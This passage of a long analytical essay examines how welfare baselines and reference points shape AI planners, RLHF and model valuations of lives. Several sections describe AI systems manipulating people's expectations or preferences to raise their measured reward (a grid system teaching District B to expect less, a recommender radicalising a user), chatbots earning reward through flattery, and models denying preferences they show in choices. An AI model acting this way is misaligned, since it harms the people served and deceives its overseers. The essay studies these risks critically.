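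In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that the best agreement in a bargaining problem is the one that maximises the product of everyone's gains above their fallbacks. A person's fallback is the welfare they would have without an agreement.

Only the Nash product includes a baseline in its formula. A planner can add one to the other rules by measuring each person's welfare relative to what that person has or expects.

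### When a baseline cancels out

Suppose the planner measures Peter's welfare from a personal baseline *b*₁ and Paul's from *b*₂, and then adds the two. The difference between outcome X and outcome Y is

[(*u*₁(X) − *b*₁) + (*u*₂(X) − *b*₂)] − [(*u*₁(Y) − *b*₁) + (*u*₂(Y) − *b*₂)]
= [*u*₁(X) + *u*₂(X)] − [*u*₁(Y) + *u*₂(Y)].

Each baseline is subtracted once and added once, so both cancel. X therefore beats Y with the baselines exactly when it beats Y without them, and the same holds for any number of people. Baselines also cancel in the weighted averages that Rosenfeld and Xu use, as long as the planner fixes the weights beforehand.

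If utility is the logarithm of income, moving $10,000 from Peter, who earns $90,000, to Paul, who earns $30,000, lowers Peter's utility by ln(90/80) ≈ 0.12 and raises Paul's by ln(40/30) ≈ 0.29. The transfer raises total utility whether Peter regards his $90,000 as rightfully his or as a windfall.

The proof assumes that the baselines are the same in every outcome. A policy that changes what people expect, like the German retirement reform, can therefore change the total. It also assumes that the planner adds up the differences as they stand. A fixed baseline can affect the ranking only if the planner does something else with them:

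- puts a kink at the baseline, by multiplying losses by λ
- applies a cut-off, by ignoring welfare above the baseline, as a strict threshold does
- bends the differences along a curve, as the priority rule does
- multiplies them together, as the Nash product does

Maximin also has a kink, at the point where one person overtakes another as the worst off. In the power shortage, maximin in hours protects District B. But if the planner applies it to hours *above what residents expect* (24 in A and 4 in B), cutting A leaves A at −4 and B at 4, while cutting B leaves both at 0. Maximin and the priority rule then both favour cutting B. With expectations as the baseline, these rules protect the residents who are more easily disappointed, although they are supposed to help the worse off.

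Auditors can also use the proof to check a developer's claim that a system simply adds up welfare. If the system's recommendations change when only people's expectations change, then either the formula contains one of these four devices or the expectations have entered the utility estimates.

### Comparing people, or not

To use the utilitarian sum, the planner needs a unit of welfare to be the same size for everyone, but each person's scale can have a different zero point. To use maximin, the planner needs to know whether Paul in one outcome is worse off than Peter in another, but not by how much. The priority rule requires both kinds of comparison, because the value it gives to a gain depends on how well off the person was before it.

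The Nash product still works if each person's welfare is measured on a scale with its own zero and its own units. Tripling all of one person's numbers triples the product in every outcome, so the ranking stays the same. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) measures how much welfare a system loses when everyone in it acts selfishly, as the ratio of the best achievable welfare to the worst that selfish players settle into. In a two-player example, tripling the numbers used for one player's payoffs changed nobody's behaviour, but the ratio based on the sum rose from 1.5 to 1.625, while the ratio based on the Nash product stayed at 2.25.

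So an engineer who distrusts all comparisons between people has a good reason to choose the Nash product, but somebody then has to supply the fallbacks. Shilov and colleagues use the outcome in which nobody receives any resources, which everyone likes less than any real allocation. That is a natural choice for sharing bandwidth on a network, but Peter already has $90,000 and may not accept a starting point of zero.

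### Moving money from Peter to Paul

Suppose first that the planner maximises the sum of the logarithms of incomes, without reference points, and that no money is lost in transfers. The value of an extra thousand dollars to each person is then proportional to 1/(income), so moving money from Peter to Paul helps as long as Peter has more. The sum is highest when both have $60,000.

Now add the gain-loss term from Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, with η = 1 and λ = 2, and take current incomes as the reference points. With income in thousands, taking the next thousand from Peter costs (1 + ηλ)/*x* = 3/*x*, where *x* is what he has left. Giving it to Paul is worth (1 + η)/*y* = 2/*y*, where *y* is what he has by then. The transfer raises total welfare only if 2/*y* is larger than 3/*x*, which means that

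*x*/*y* > (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η) = 3/2.

Peter starts with three times Paul's income, so some redistribution passes the test. The transfer stops when the ratio reaches 1.5, at $72,000 for Peter and $48,000 for Paul. If Peter had started with $70,000 and Paul with $50,000, the planner would have moved nothing. With λ = 3, which matches the usual finding that losses weigh about twice as much as gains overall, the transfer stops at $80,000 for Peter and $40,000 for Paul, a third of the way to equality.

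Loss aversion reduces the transfer in the first case because Paul expects so little, so it is not a general argument against redistribution. If both men expect $60,000, perhaps because the government announced the policy years ago, the optimum is 60/60 again. Peter's income above $60,000 is now a gain, which counts 2/*x*, and Paul's shortfall is a loss, which counts 3/*y*. Even if Peter still expects $90,000, the optimum is 60/60 as long as Paul expects at least $60,000, because both men's losses then carry the extra weight.

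In practice some money does get lost, through administration or because people work less when taxes rise. These incentive effects are the standard reason for stopping short of equality, and estimates of their size vary widely. The rules come apart once they enter the calculation. Suppose that Paul receives only 50 cents of every dollar taken from Peter:

| Rule | Nothing lost | Half of each dollar lost |
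|---|---|---|
| Sum, no reference points | 60/60 | 75/37.5 |
| Sum, current incomes as reference points | 72/48 | 90/30 |
| Sum, both expect 60 | 60/60 | 60/45 |
| Priority, adding up −1/income | 60/60 | 62/44 |
| Maximin | 60/60 | 50/50 |

With current incomes as reference points, the planner now leaves everything as it is. Under maximin, the planner takes $40,000 from Peter to give Paul $20,000, which loses a lot of money to help the worse-off man. In the right-hand column, the choice of reference point alone changes Peter's income by $30,000, more than the difference between the plain sum and maximin.

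### What happens if they don't agree?

Suppose Peter and Paul could earn $160,000 between them by going into business together, and have to decide how to split it. If they fail to agree, Peter goes back to earning $90,000 and Paul to earning $30,000. If utility equals income, the Nash product is (*x* − 90)(*y* − 30), where *x* and *y* are Peter's and Paul's shares in thousands of dollars. It is largest when each gains $20,000, so Peter gets $110,000 and Paul gets $50,000. If both fallbacks are zero, the product is *xy*, and maximising it gives each of them $80,000.

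The general formula for Peter's share is

*x* = (160 + *f*₁ − *f*₂)/2.

Each extra dollar in Peter's fallback brings him 50 cents and costs Paul 50 cents, so each has a reason to exaggerate his own fallback or worsen the other's.

The result is different for a pure transfer, where there is only the original 120 to share. If the fallbacks are 90 and 30, any payment to Paul puts Peter below his fallback and makes the product negative, so the Nash product rules out redistribution, however poor Paul is. With fallbacks of zero, the result is 60/60, the same as for the sum of logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. An engineer who picks the Nash product to avoid value judgments therefore still makes the most important one when choosing the fallbacks.

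### May unjust holdings set the fallback?

Suppose Peter's income is high because he bribed an official to give him Paul's land, which yields $40,000 a year. Without the bribe, Peter's fallback would be $50,000 and Paul's would be $70,000. If each gets his fallback plus half of what remains of the $160,000, Peter gets $70,000 and Paul gets $90,000, instead of $110,000 and $50,000. If Peter had taken the land from a third person who has since died without heirs, correcting only Peter's fallback would give Peter $90,000 and Paul $70,000.

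The argument for using the uncorrected figures is that they describe what will happen if talks fail. If a mediator proposes 70 to Peter when he can walk away with 90, he won't agree, and Paul will be left with 30. This is a fair argument in mediation, but a much weaker one when the AI advises a government on taxes, because Peter can't simply walk away from a tax.

It also matters whether an agreement will last. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier told a story about slaveholders who offer to stop using force if their slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides would gain compared with slavery. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to keep serving, because only the threat of force made the offer attractive. Gauthier concluded that bargaining should start from what each side has, excluding anything it got by making the other worse off.

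Most people seem to care how the rich got their money, though not always in the way Western theories suggest. *Not My Money to Touch* (Chen, Huang and Mo, 2023) reports an online experiment with a nationally representative sample in China. Reading about people who got rich through lucky opportunities during the shift from a planned to a market economy made participants less willing to tax the rich. They considered this wealth about as fair as a lottery win, far less fair than a self-made entrepreneur's, and much more legitimate than wealth from corruption.

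If public opinion were the test, then, Peter could keep a fallback based on luck but not one based on bribes. Opinion can't settle what Peter owes Paul, but the distinction seems right, if incomplete. The harder problem is correcting a fallback in practice, which requires a history of who took what from whom. The older the injustice, the more guesswork this involves. An AI system without that history could report the split under several fallbacks. If it instead used current holdings because it had no other figures, Peter's bribe would count in his favour.

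### Do people respect other people's reference points?

In *Reference points and redistributive preferences*, Charité, Fisman and colleagues (2022) put ordinary Americans in the planner's position. A coin flip had assigned $5 to one stranger and $15 to another. Participants could move money between the two but had no stake themselves. Some read that the strangers already knew their initial amounts, while others read that the strangers would learn only the final amounts.

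Participants moved $4.37 on average when the strangers knew nothing, close to the $5 needed for equality. They moved almost 20% less when the strangers knew their amounts, and the share who moved nothing rose from 12% to about 25%. Hardly anyone chose a partial transfer. Charité and colleagues suggest that a partial transfer is unattractive because it disappoints the richer person without achieving equality.

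For comparison, they told another group that the amounts reflected scores on questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam. That reduced redistribution by $1.81, so knowing one's starting amount had 42% as large an effect as having earned it.

These results call for caution because most of the choices were hypothetical, though the effect also appeared in a session where each decision had a 10% chance of being carried out. Participants may also have been reluctant to break what looked like a promise. The effect was somewhat smaller and only marginally significant when they read that the strangers had been warned the amounts might change. A similar experiment by Ingvild Almås and colleagues in 2020 found no effect in the United States and at most a small one in Norway, but there too the recipients knew that someone might change their pay. It also isn't clear that people project their own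 loss aversion onto others. Charité, Fisman and Kuziemko thought they did in *Reference Points and Redistributive Preferences* (2015), but the published version found no stronger effect among people who were more loss averse.

The results explain well why voters might tolerate inequality that a utilitarian would not, but they do little to justify it, as Charité and colleagues acknowledge. They cite the economist Gunnar Myrdal's study of race in the American South in the 1940s, in which white Southerners told him that Black people were used to living on little and so felt poverty less. Myrdal found this reasoning widespread even among educated people, but seldom saw it in respectable print any more. An AI system trained to imitate how people redistribute could learn to discount the poverty of people who are thought to be used to it, without anyone having to defend that reasoning.

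Charité and colleagues also point out that disappointment fades, so even a planner who gives reference points full weight need not protect them forever. Suppose Peter and Paul get used to their new incomes after one year, and the planner gives each of the next ten years equal weight. The gain-loss term applies only in the first year, so the critical income ratio falls from 3/2 to 12/11, and the planner transfers income until the split is about 63/57. A planner who looks only one year ahead would stop at 72/48 and make no further transfers, because the ratio would still be exactly 1.5 the following year. If reference points instead grow stronger the longer people hold them, the planner has a reason to redistribute early.

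### An AI that ran for election

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind tried to avoid choosing a welfare function by letting people vote. Groups of four played an online investment game. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same number, between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60%. A "referee" then divided the fund.

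Three simple schemes served as rivals for the AI. Suppose the richer player gives 5 of his 10 coins and the others each give both of their 2. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the schemes divide it as follows:

| Scheme | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins given | 2.5 | 5.0 |

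The last scheme uses a personal baseline, since it measures each player's contribution against what that player had available to give. Under this scheme, the richer player ends the round with 7.5 coins when he could have kept all 10, so a planner can't ignore his fallback.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to play and vote like humans, then trained the AI referee to win as many of the networks' votes as possible. Its scheme broadly followed the last row of the table, but returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. New human players then tried it against each rival and voted. It won 66% of votes against equal shares, 61% against payment by coins given, and 54.5% against payment by fraction given, though this last lead disappeared under the most unequal conditions. It also won 63% against human referees, whom the researchers had trained for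 about an hour and paid per vote.

A second AI, trained on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings, paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, everyone ended up worse off, and 57% of people preferred the first AI's scheme.

A scheme can win a vote without maximising welfare, because a vote records which scheme a player prefers but not by how much. A majority with a little to gain can therefore outvote a minority with a lot to lose. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger but consider it less acute in their game, because the poor outnumbered the rich. In a city where District B had fewer residents than District A, the same method could easily black out B.

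Later work changed both the training and the goal. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that started from random redistribution and, after about seven rounds of play and voting, became more popular than strong schemes devised by people. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) dropped the votes and trained a planner to maximise the total money players took home, a utilitarian sum. The planner handed out resources from a shared pool that lasted only if players put enough back. Its scheme produced a surplus about 150% greater than that of the best simple alternative, which gave each player resources in proportion to what they had last returned. The outcome was also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (0 means perfect equality) of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4.

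The planner had no instruction to promote equality. Under the proportional scheme, players who received little had little to give back and dropped out, so no game ended with all four still taking part. The planner excluded players who gave nothing back, but only briefly. This incentive effect favoured equality, and it came from a rule in which no personal baseline could have changed the ranking.

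A planner that relies on simulated people can also go wrong. Tacchetti and colleagues describe an earlier system, the AI Economist, that set taxes to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. It arrived at marginal rates above 50% for everyone and up to 80% for people on lower incomes. As of 2025, they considered the field mostly at the proof-of-concept stage, with no AI-designed scheme ready to redistribute real wealth.

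### Choosing without knowing your place

Another way to stop people from favouring their own baseline is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which they choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Rawls predicted that they would protect the worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise total utility. Someone with an equal chance of being Peter or Paul has an expected utility of ½*u*₁ + ½*u*₂, which is highest exactly when *u*₁ + *u*₂ is highest.

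*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested this in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants harvested trees in groups of four, on fields ranging from sparse to dense, with help from an AI assistant. They chose whether the assistant should help the players who were worst off at the start or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Only some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose.

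In four of the studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the worst off, with odds between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high. The effect was not significant in the fifth study, which called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them. The veil therefore seems to work partly by getting people to think about what a principle means. Participants behind it mentioned fairness more often in most of the studies, and in the first study fairness predicted their choices far better than their attitudes to risk did.

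The researchers then moved participants to a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some of those who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to gain by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Most people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and now stood to lose from it abandoned that principle, whether or not they had first chosen behind the veil.

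This is better evidence about what people will stand by than a poll of what they are used to, because people who don't know which field is theirs can't argue from the harvest they expect. Still, the stakes were a £1.50 bonus, and the researchers, writing in Nautilus, called the work a proof of concept with relatively few participants in the United Kingdom. They also offered only two principles. In an earlier experiment by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups discussed a wider choice of principles and favoured maximising overall income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst off.

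Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated that experiment with groups of AI agents. The agents favoured the same compromise and agreed on it much more uniformly than the humans had, though their judgments varied with the underlying model and the language of their assigned personas. A guaranteed minimum is an absolute standard, and someone still has to set its level. But under this compromise, Peter's $90,000 isn't protected merely because he is used to it, and Paul gets the minimum even if he expects less.

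## Which baselines are built into training on human preferences?

Developers who train a chatbot ask people which of two answers they prefer, and the training method combines these choices into a single standard for everybody. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading labs use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). Developers seldom ask anyone for a rule, whereas participants in studies who vote on a scheme or choose behind a veil of ignorance know they are choosing a rule for sharing things out.

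### From choices to a single reward

RLHF has three steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers repeat this with many people and many requests.
2. They train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a number, so that differences between the numbers predict people's choices.
3. They adjust the language model to produce answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

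The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)),

where *d* is X's reward minus Y's. If 73% of choices favour X, then *d* is about 1. That could mean that everyone leans mildly towards X, or that 73% of people always choose X and the other 27% always choose Y. The reward model gives the same numbers in both cases, because it treats all the choices as if one slightly inconsistent person had made them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical user".

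RLHF is therefore a kind of election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls it a "hidden ballot" because the formula that training optimises contains the voting rule. Without the penalty in step 3, the winner is the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons. The voters are the people the developer hired, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if they are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model optimises some implicit combination of their preferences rather than society's.

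When someone compares two answers, the only baseline for each is the other answer. Someone who picks one schedule of power cuts over another may think both are terrible. Adding 100 to every learned reward would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so the rewards can't show whether either schedule leaves anyone badly off. This doesn't matter to a planner who simply adds up welfare, because fixed baselines cancel when totals are compared. But the planner also needs a unit of welfare that is the same size for everyone, which can't be recovered from choices alone. If the difference between two answers matters twice as much to one person as to another, but her choices are half as sensitive to such differences, the two will make the same choices equally often.

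### What consistency is supposed to show

Gölz and colleagues fill these gaps with two assumptions. Each person's utility for each answer lies between 0 and 1, and everyone's choices reflect strength of preference in the same way. In the formula above, *d* becomes

β × (the person's utility from X − their utility from Y),

with the same β for everyone. When β is high, people nearly always choose the answer that is better for them, even if it is only slightly better.

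Suppose β is 5 and that, 98% of the time, residents of District A choose a schedule that spares their own district. Residents of District B, who have seen many outages, do so 73% of the time. The formula then implies that each resident of A loses 0.78 from a cut and each resident of B loses 0.20. B's residents may in fact lose less, but they may also be resigned, tired, or answering in their second language, and using the same β for both districts treats all of these as smaller losses. Low expectations could therefore reduce the weight of B's losses even though nobody asked about expectations.

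### What pooled choices can miss

Even if both assumptions hold, the choices may not reveal which answer is best on average. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the trained model delivers. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average utility they could have had.

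Suppose a city can either repair a substation or install better streetlights. The repair is worth 1 to each of the 19% of residents who live near the substation and nothing to anyone else. The streetlights are worth 0.1 to each of the other 81% and nothing to the 19%. The repair provides an average utility of 0.19, more than twice the streetlights' 0.081. But if β is 5, only 49.5% of choices favour the repair, so training on the pooled choices favours the streetlights. The residents near the substation already choose the repair over 99% of the time, so a greater need could barely raise that figure. The others choose the streetlights 62% of the time, although they have little at stake.

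Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. An alternative to RLHF, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this limit. It gives answers no individual rewards. Instead, it looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. But it would choose the streetlights too, since they win slightly more than half the time.

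RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, the best upper bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for its distortion is the square of that limit, or about 6.4 when β is 5. With the penalty, the worst case grows exponentially with β.

For example, suppose a chatbot can answer a question with a long explanation, a summary or a table. For 97% of users, the explanation is worth 1, the summary 0.2 and the table 0. For the other 3%, the table is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Nearly all the training comparisons include the explanation, which usually wins. The table beats it 3.6% of the time and the summary beats it 3.2% of the time, so the table gets a higher reward than the summary. If the original model almost never writes long explanations, the penalty for departing from that model stops training from making them common, and the chatbot learns to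 produce tables. But users would have chosen the summary over the table 71% of the time, and the summary is worth over six times as much on average. Developers would have seen this if they had compared the two directly more often.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model tends to give. One of the three researchers behind the original result is a coauthor. Without the mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards does as well as any method can, up to a constant factor. A plain-language summary of the paper adds that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. These findings are a good defence of RLHF against the charge that it breaks down whenever users disagree, but they don't help the people near the substation,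 whose problem arises even when the city compares the right options.

Distortion also has its own baseline. Because it is a ratio, it depends on what counts as zero utility. If two options have average utilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the distortion is 2. Adding 0.5 to everyone's utility for both options would raise the averages to 0.7 and 0.6 and reduce the distortion to less than 1.2, although nobody's choices would change.

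### Guarantees for groups

Average distortion can be low even when distortion within a minority is high. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. Overlap makes this difficult because a woman over 65 in District B belongs to at least three groups but receives only one answer. Training a separate model for every combination of groups would quickly become impractical, since 20 groups can produce over a million combinations. The method instead trains one model that takes each user's groups into account. The number of comparisons it needs grows slowly as the list gets longer, though small groups require more data.

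Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. That group therefore got roughly 93% of what the best fixed mix of coffees would have given it, compared with 78% under Nash learning.

This method works well for coffee because giving one drinker a dark roast takes nothing from anyone else, but in a power shortage the operators can't give both districts the schedule they prefer. The guarantee also compares each group's result only with the best fixed option for that group. If the best outcome available is worth 0.9 to district A and 0.2 to district B, a model that delivers both has a distortion of 1 in each district, which doesn't reflect the gap between them.

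### Better than a coin toss

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make their baseline explicit. They compare a model with one that picks at random between two options. A person's welfare is the average, over all the decisions the model makes, of

(their utility from X − their utility from Y) × (the chance that the model picks X − ½).

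If a coin toss between two options counts as zero welfare, a model that always picks the option someone prefers gives that person positive welfare, and one that always picks the other gives them negative welfare. This baseline is convenient for a method that learns from choices because the calculation uses only differences in utility. Developers can then maximise total welfare subject to a floor, such as a rule that no person or group may do worse than under the coin toss. In effect, this gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor.

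In the power shortage, suppose as before that an hour lost below the 12-hour standard counts three times as much as one lost above it. Cutting A then costs A 4, and cutting B costs B 12. The floor determines how often the operators may cut A:

| Lowest welfare allowed for either district | How often A loses power instead of B | A's welfare | B's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | −2 | +6 | +4 |
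| −1 | 75% | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each limit on harm protects District A, which already has more electricity. A's residents count as harmed because they would have done better under a coin toss, and the calculation doesn't include the 20 hours they would still have. Wojtowicz and colleagues also suggest protecting the worst-off person with a floor at the highest level everyone can reach at once. That level is also 0 here, because "worst off" means furthest below the coin toss, not having the least electricity.

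The table covers a single repeated decision in which one side always loses. A model that makes many kinds of decisions can let each side win on the issues it cares about most, so everyone does better than under a coin toss. The method could also use a floor based on the status quo or some other reference, but choices between pairs of options don't show which reference is fair.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the framework to real choices. In the kidney data, people chose between two patients described by five features, including years on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. In the food data, 19 people involved with the 412 Food Rescue programme each made 45 choices between possible recipients described by features such as poverty and distance. In both cases, people mostly agreed on whether a feature should count for or against a candidate but disagreed about how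 much.

That agreement reduces the welfare lost under a crude rule that picks a respondent at random for each decision and follows that person's view. The rule fell short of the best achievable total welfare by 15.7% in the kidney data, 31.0% in the food data, and 41.8% on trolley problems, where people disagreed more. In the researchers' model, RLHF amounts to the same rule if everyone labels an equal share of the questions the system will later face and always chooses consistently. When choices are not perfectly consistent, people can gain influence over RLHF by answering more decisively than they feel.

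These figures measure the respondents' welfare, defined as how well the decisions match their views. The total doesn't include the welfare of the patients waiting for kidneys or the households that need food. Obesity was one of the five features in the kidney data. If respondents all agreed that obese patients should wait longer, the method would record no harm when one of those patients died waiting.

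A fourth dataset comes closer to measuring the welfare of the people a system serves, because 2,387 people judged chatbot answers of the kind they might receive themselves. Some of them fared worse than they would have under a coin toss, both with RLHF and with a model that maximised total welfare. Floors prevented this but lowered the average, mostly because of accommodating a small number of people.

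### Teaching people to expect less

So far, people's preferences and expectations have stayed the same while the system learned about them. But a system that talks to people can also change what they prefer and expect. Suppose the residents of District B have come to rely on 8 hours of power a day, and a shortage now leaves them with 4. An AI system tries to minimise the number of hours by which supply falls below what people expect, so B adds 4 hours of harm each day. The system can also send messages that persuade residents to expect only 4 hours, but the messages annoy them as much as 10 hours of shortfall would. If the system plans two days ahead, it won't send them, because they would avoid only 8 hours of measured harm. If it plans three days ahead, they would avoid 12, so it will. B's measured harm then falls to zero, though its residents still have half the power they had before.

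The gain is harder to dismiss as a measurement error because of the earlier result that lower reference points can raise welfare. If the messages relieve real disappointment, some of the gain is real. But the system has the same incentive to send them even when it could have found B more power.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies such incentives in general. In its main example, a recommender system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but once he has changed, he rates each further one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Planning fewer steps ahead does not reliably prevent harmful influence, because some kinds, such as clickbait, bring immediate reward and do their damage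 later.

Standard RLHF has been compared to judging a system by what the person thinks at the end, since people rate an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore earn a higher reward by flattering the reader or leaving out a problem. *RLHS* (2025) addresses one form of this. When people rate advice, they have to predict how well it will work out, and the advice itself can distort their prediction. The paper proposes simulating what happens next and asking for the rating afterwards. That should catch a chatbot that promises residents 8 hours of power when only 4 are coming, but it wouldn't catch one that tells them to expect 4 hours and then delivers 4, because everything it said would turn out to be true.

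### Which version of a person should judge?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system that can change the people it serves. Six of them differ in whose judgment counts:

| Whose judgment counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system can gain by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Objections they had at the start no longer count |
| The person at the start | Later changes of mind don't count, however good the reasons |
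| The person as they would have become without the system | The system has no reason to help them do better than that |
| One version chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version the person could become | Often the only policy acceptable to all of them is to do nothing |

Of the other two, one forbids the system from changing how preferences develop, and the other stops it from planning ahead at all. Carroll and colleagues find that every option either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

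Using people's expectations before deployment as a fixed baseline (the third row) removes the reward for the messages to District B. If the baseline stays at 8 hours, a supply of 4 hours counts as 4 hours short, whatever residents come to believe. But the result then depends heavily on the deployment date. If the operators had installed the system a year earlier, when residents still expected 4 hours, it would have treated 4 as enough ever since, even after residents learned that the grid could supply more.

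Holding a person's preferences fixed can also harm that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him one even though he is unhappy.

A common standard of 12 hours is also a baseline fixed in advance, but it doesn't depend on what anyone expected on a particular date. A meter can measure the shortfall, so the system can't improve its score just by what it tells people. Someone outside the system still has to choose the standard and needs the authority to change it when people's needs change.

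Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that systems can avoid shaping what people want, and propose limits on how they do it. One limit caps how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences from where they would have gone under a reference policy, such as minimal intervention. If applied to expectations, the cap would limit raising them as much as lowering them. Suppose the cap is 4 hours, and under the reference policy District A's residents would keep expecting 24 hours and B's would keep expecting 4. The system could persuade A's residents to expect 20 hours, but it could not lead B's residents to expect the 12-hour standard, a change of 8 hours. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination. They allow for other reference policies, but don't say how to choose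 one.

### Judging a change by how it came about

Another approach is to ask whether a change in someone's preferences or expectations was legitimate. Two more of Kanwal and Tran's limits could serve as tests. People should still endorse what happened when they look back, and the system shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate. These limits rule out much manipulation, including lies about how much power is available. But people who have given up on better service may endorse what happened to them, and a system that controls the supply can make their low expectations accurate by providing poor service.

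Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences should not be the target of alignment. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, they argue, often differently in different contexts, and adding up stated preferences may not track people's welfare. They propose that a system should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. For a system that runs a power grid, such a standard might require honest notice of every power cut and forbid messages meant to reduce complaints.

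These are hard to tell apart. A notice that lets a clinic move its vaccines and a campaign that teaches residents to settle for less can both lower expectations by 4 hours. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob, in whose case the same numbers can describe influence that seems sinister or helpful, depending on the story attached to them. A formula may therefore be unable to identify which changes are legitimate.

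The operators can avoid part of this problem by crediting the system for the vaccines its notice saved, which are a real reduction in damage, and giving it no credit for a drop in complaints or expectations. The system would then have a reason to warn the clinic but nothing to gain from making residents resigned. This leaves out any real relief that the campaign would have brought them. It also leaves open who should negotiate the standard, and on what terms. B's residents might ask for little because they expect little, and a system that had spent a year talking to them could have influenced what they asked for.

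## How do current AI systems weigh harms to different populations?

A trained model will answer questions about whose loss matters more, even without an agreed standard. Researchers have begun to measure these answers by giving models thousands of choices between outcomes and by having them allocate scarce resources.

### How many American lives for one Japanese life?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked them to answer "A" or "B" for the one they preferred. The researchers asked each question in both orders to cancel out any habit of picking the first option. They then used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome, allowing for some random variation. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, where a model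 prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

To compare lives, they varied the number of people and their country, and fitted a curve for each country:

utility = *a* × ln(number of lives) + *b*.

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio between the numbers of lives at which their curves reach the same utility. For GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since replaced, about ten American lives counted the same as one Japanese life. GPT-4o also ranked American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

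The exchange rate depends partly on how much a model responds to numbers, so GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate need not mean that it values a Japanese person ten times as much as an American. If *a* is the same for both countries, the rate is e^(gap/*a*), where the gap is the difference between their values of *b*. Suppose a model would save one Japanese person rather than one American 68% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.46 if the random part has a standard deviation of 1. With *a* = 1, the exchange rate is 1.6. With *a* = 0.2, it is 10, but that model would also save ten Japanese people rather than one only 68% of the time. Its worst fault would be giving so little weight to the number of people saved.

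Forced choice causes a related problem, because a model that values two lives equally can only show it by choosing each about half the time. Any slight tendency that breaks the tie then looks like a preference between nationalities. The choices also imperfectly predict what models do when they can answer freely. On open-ended questions, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

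### The same choices in a news article

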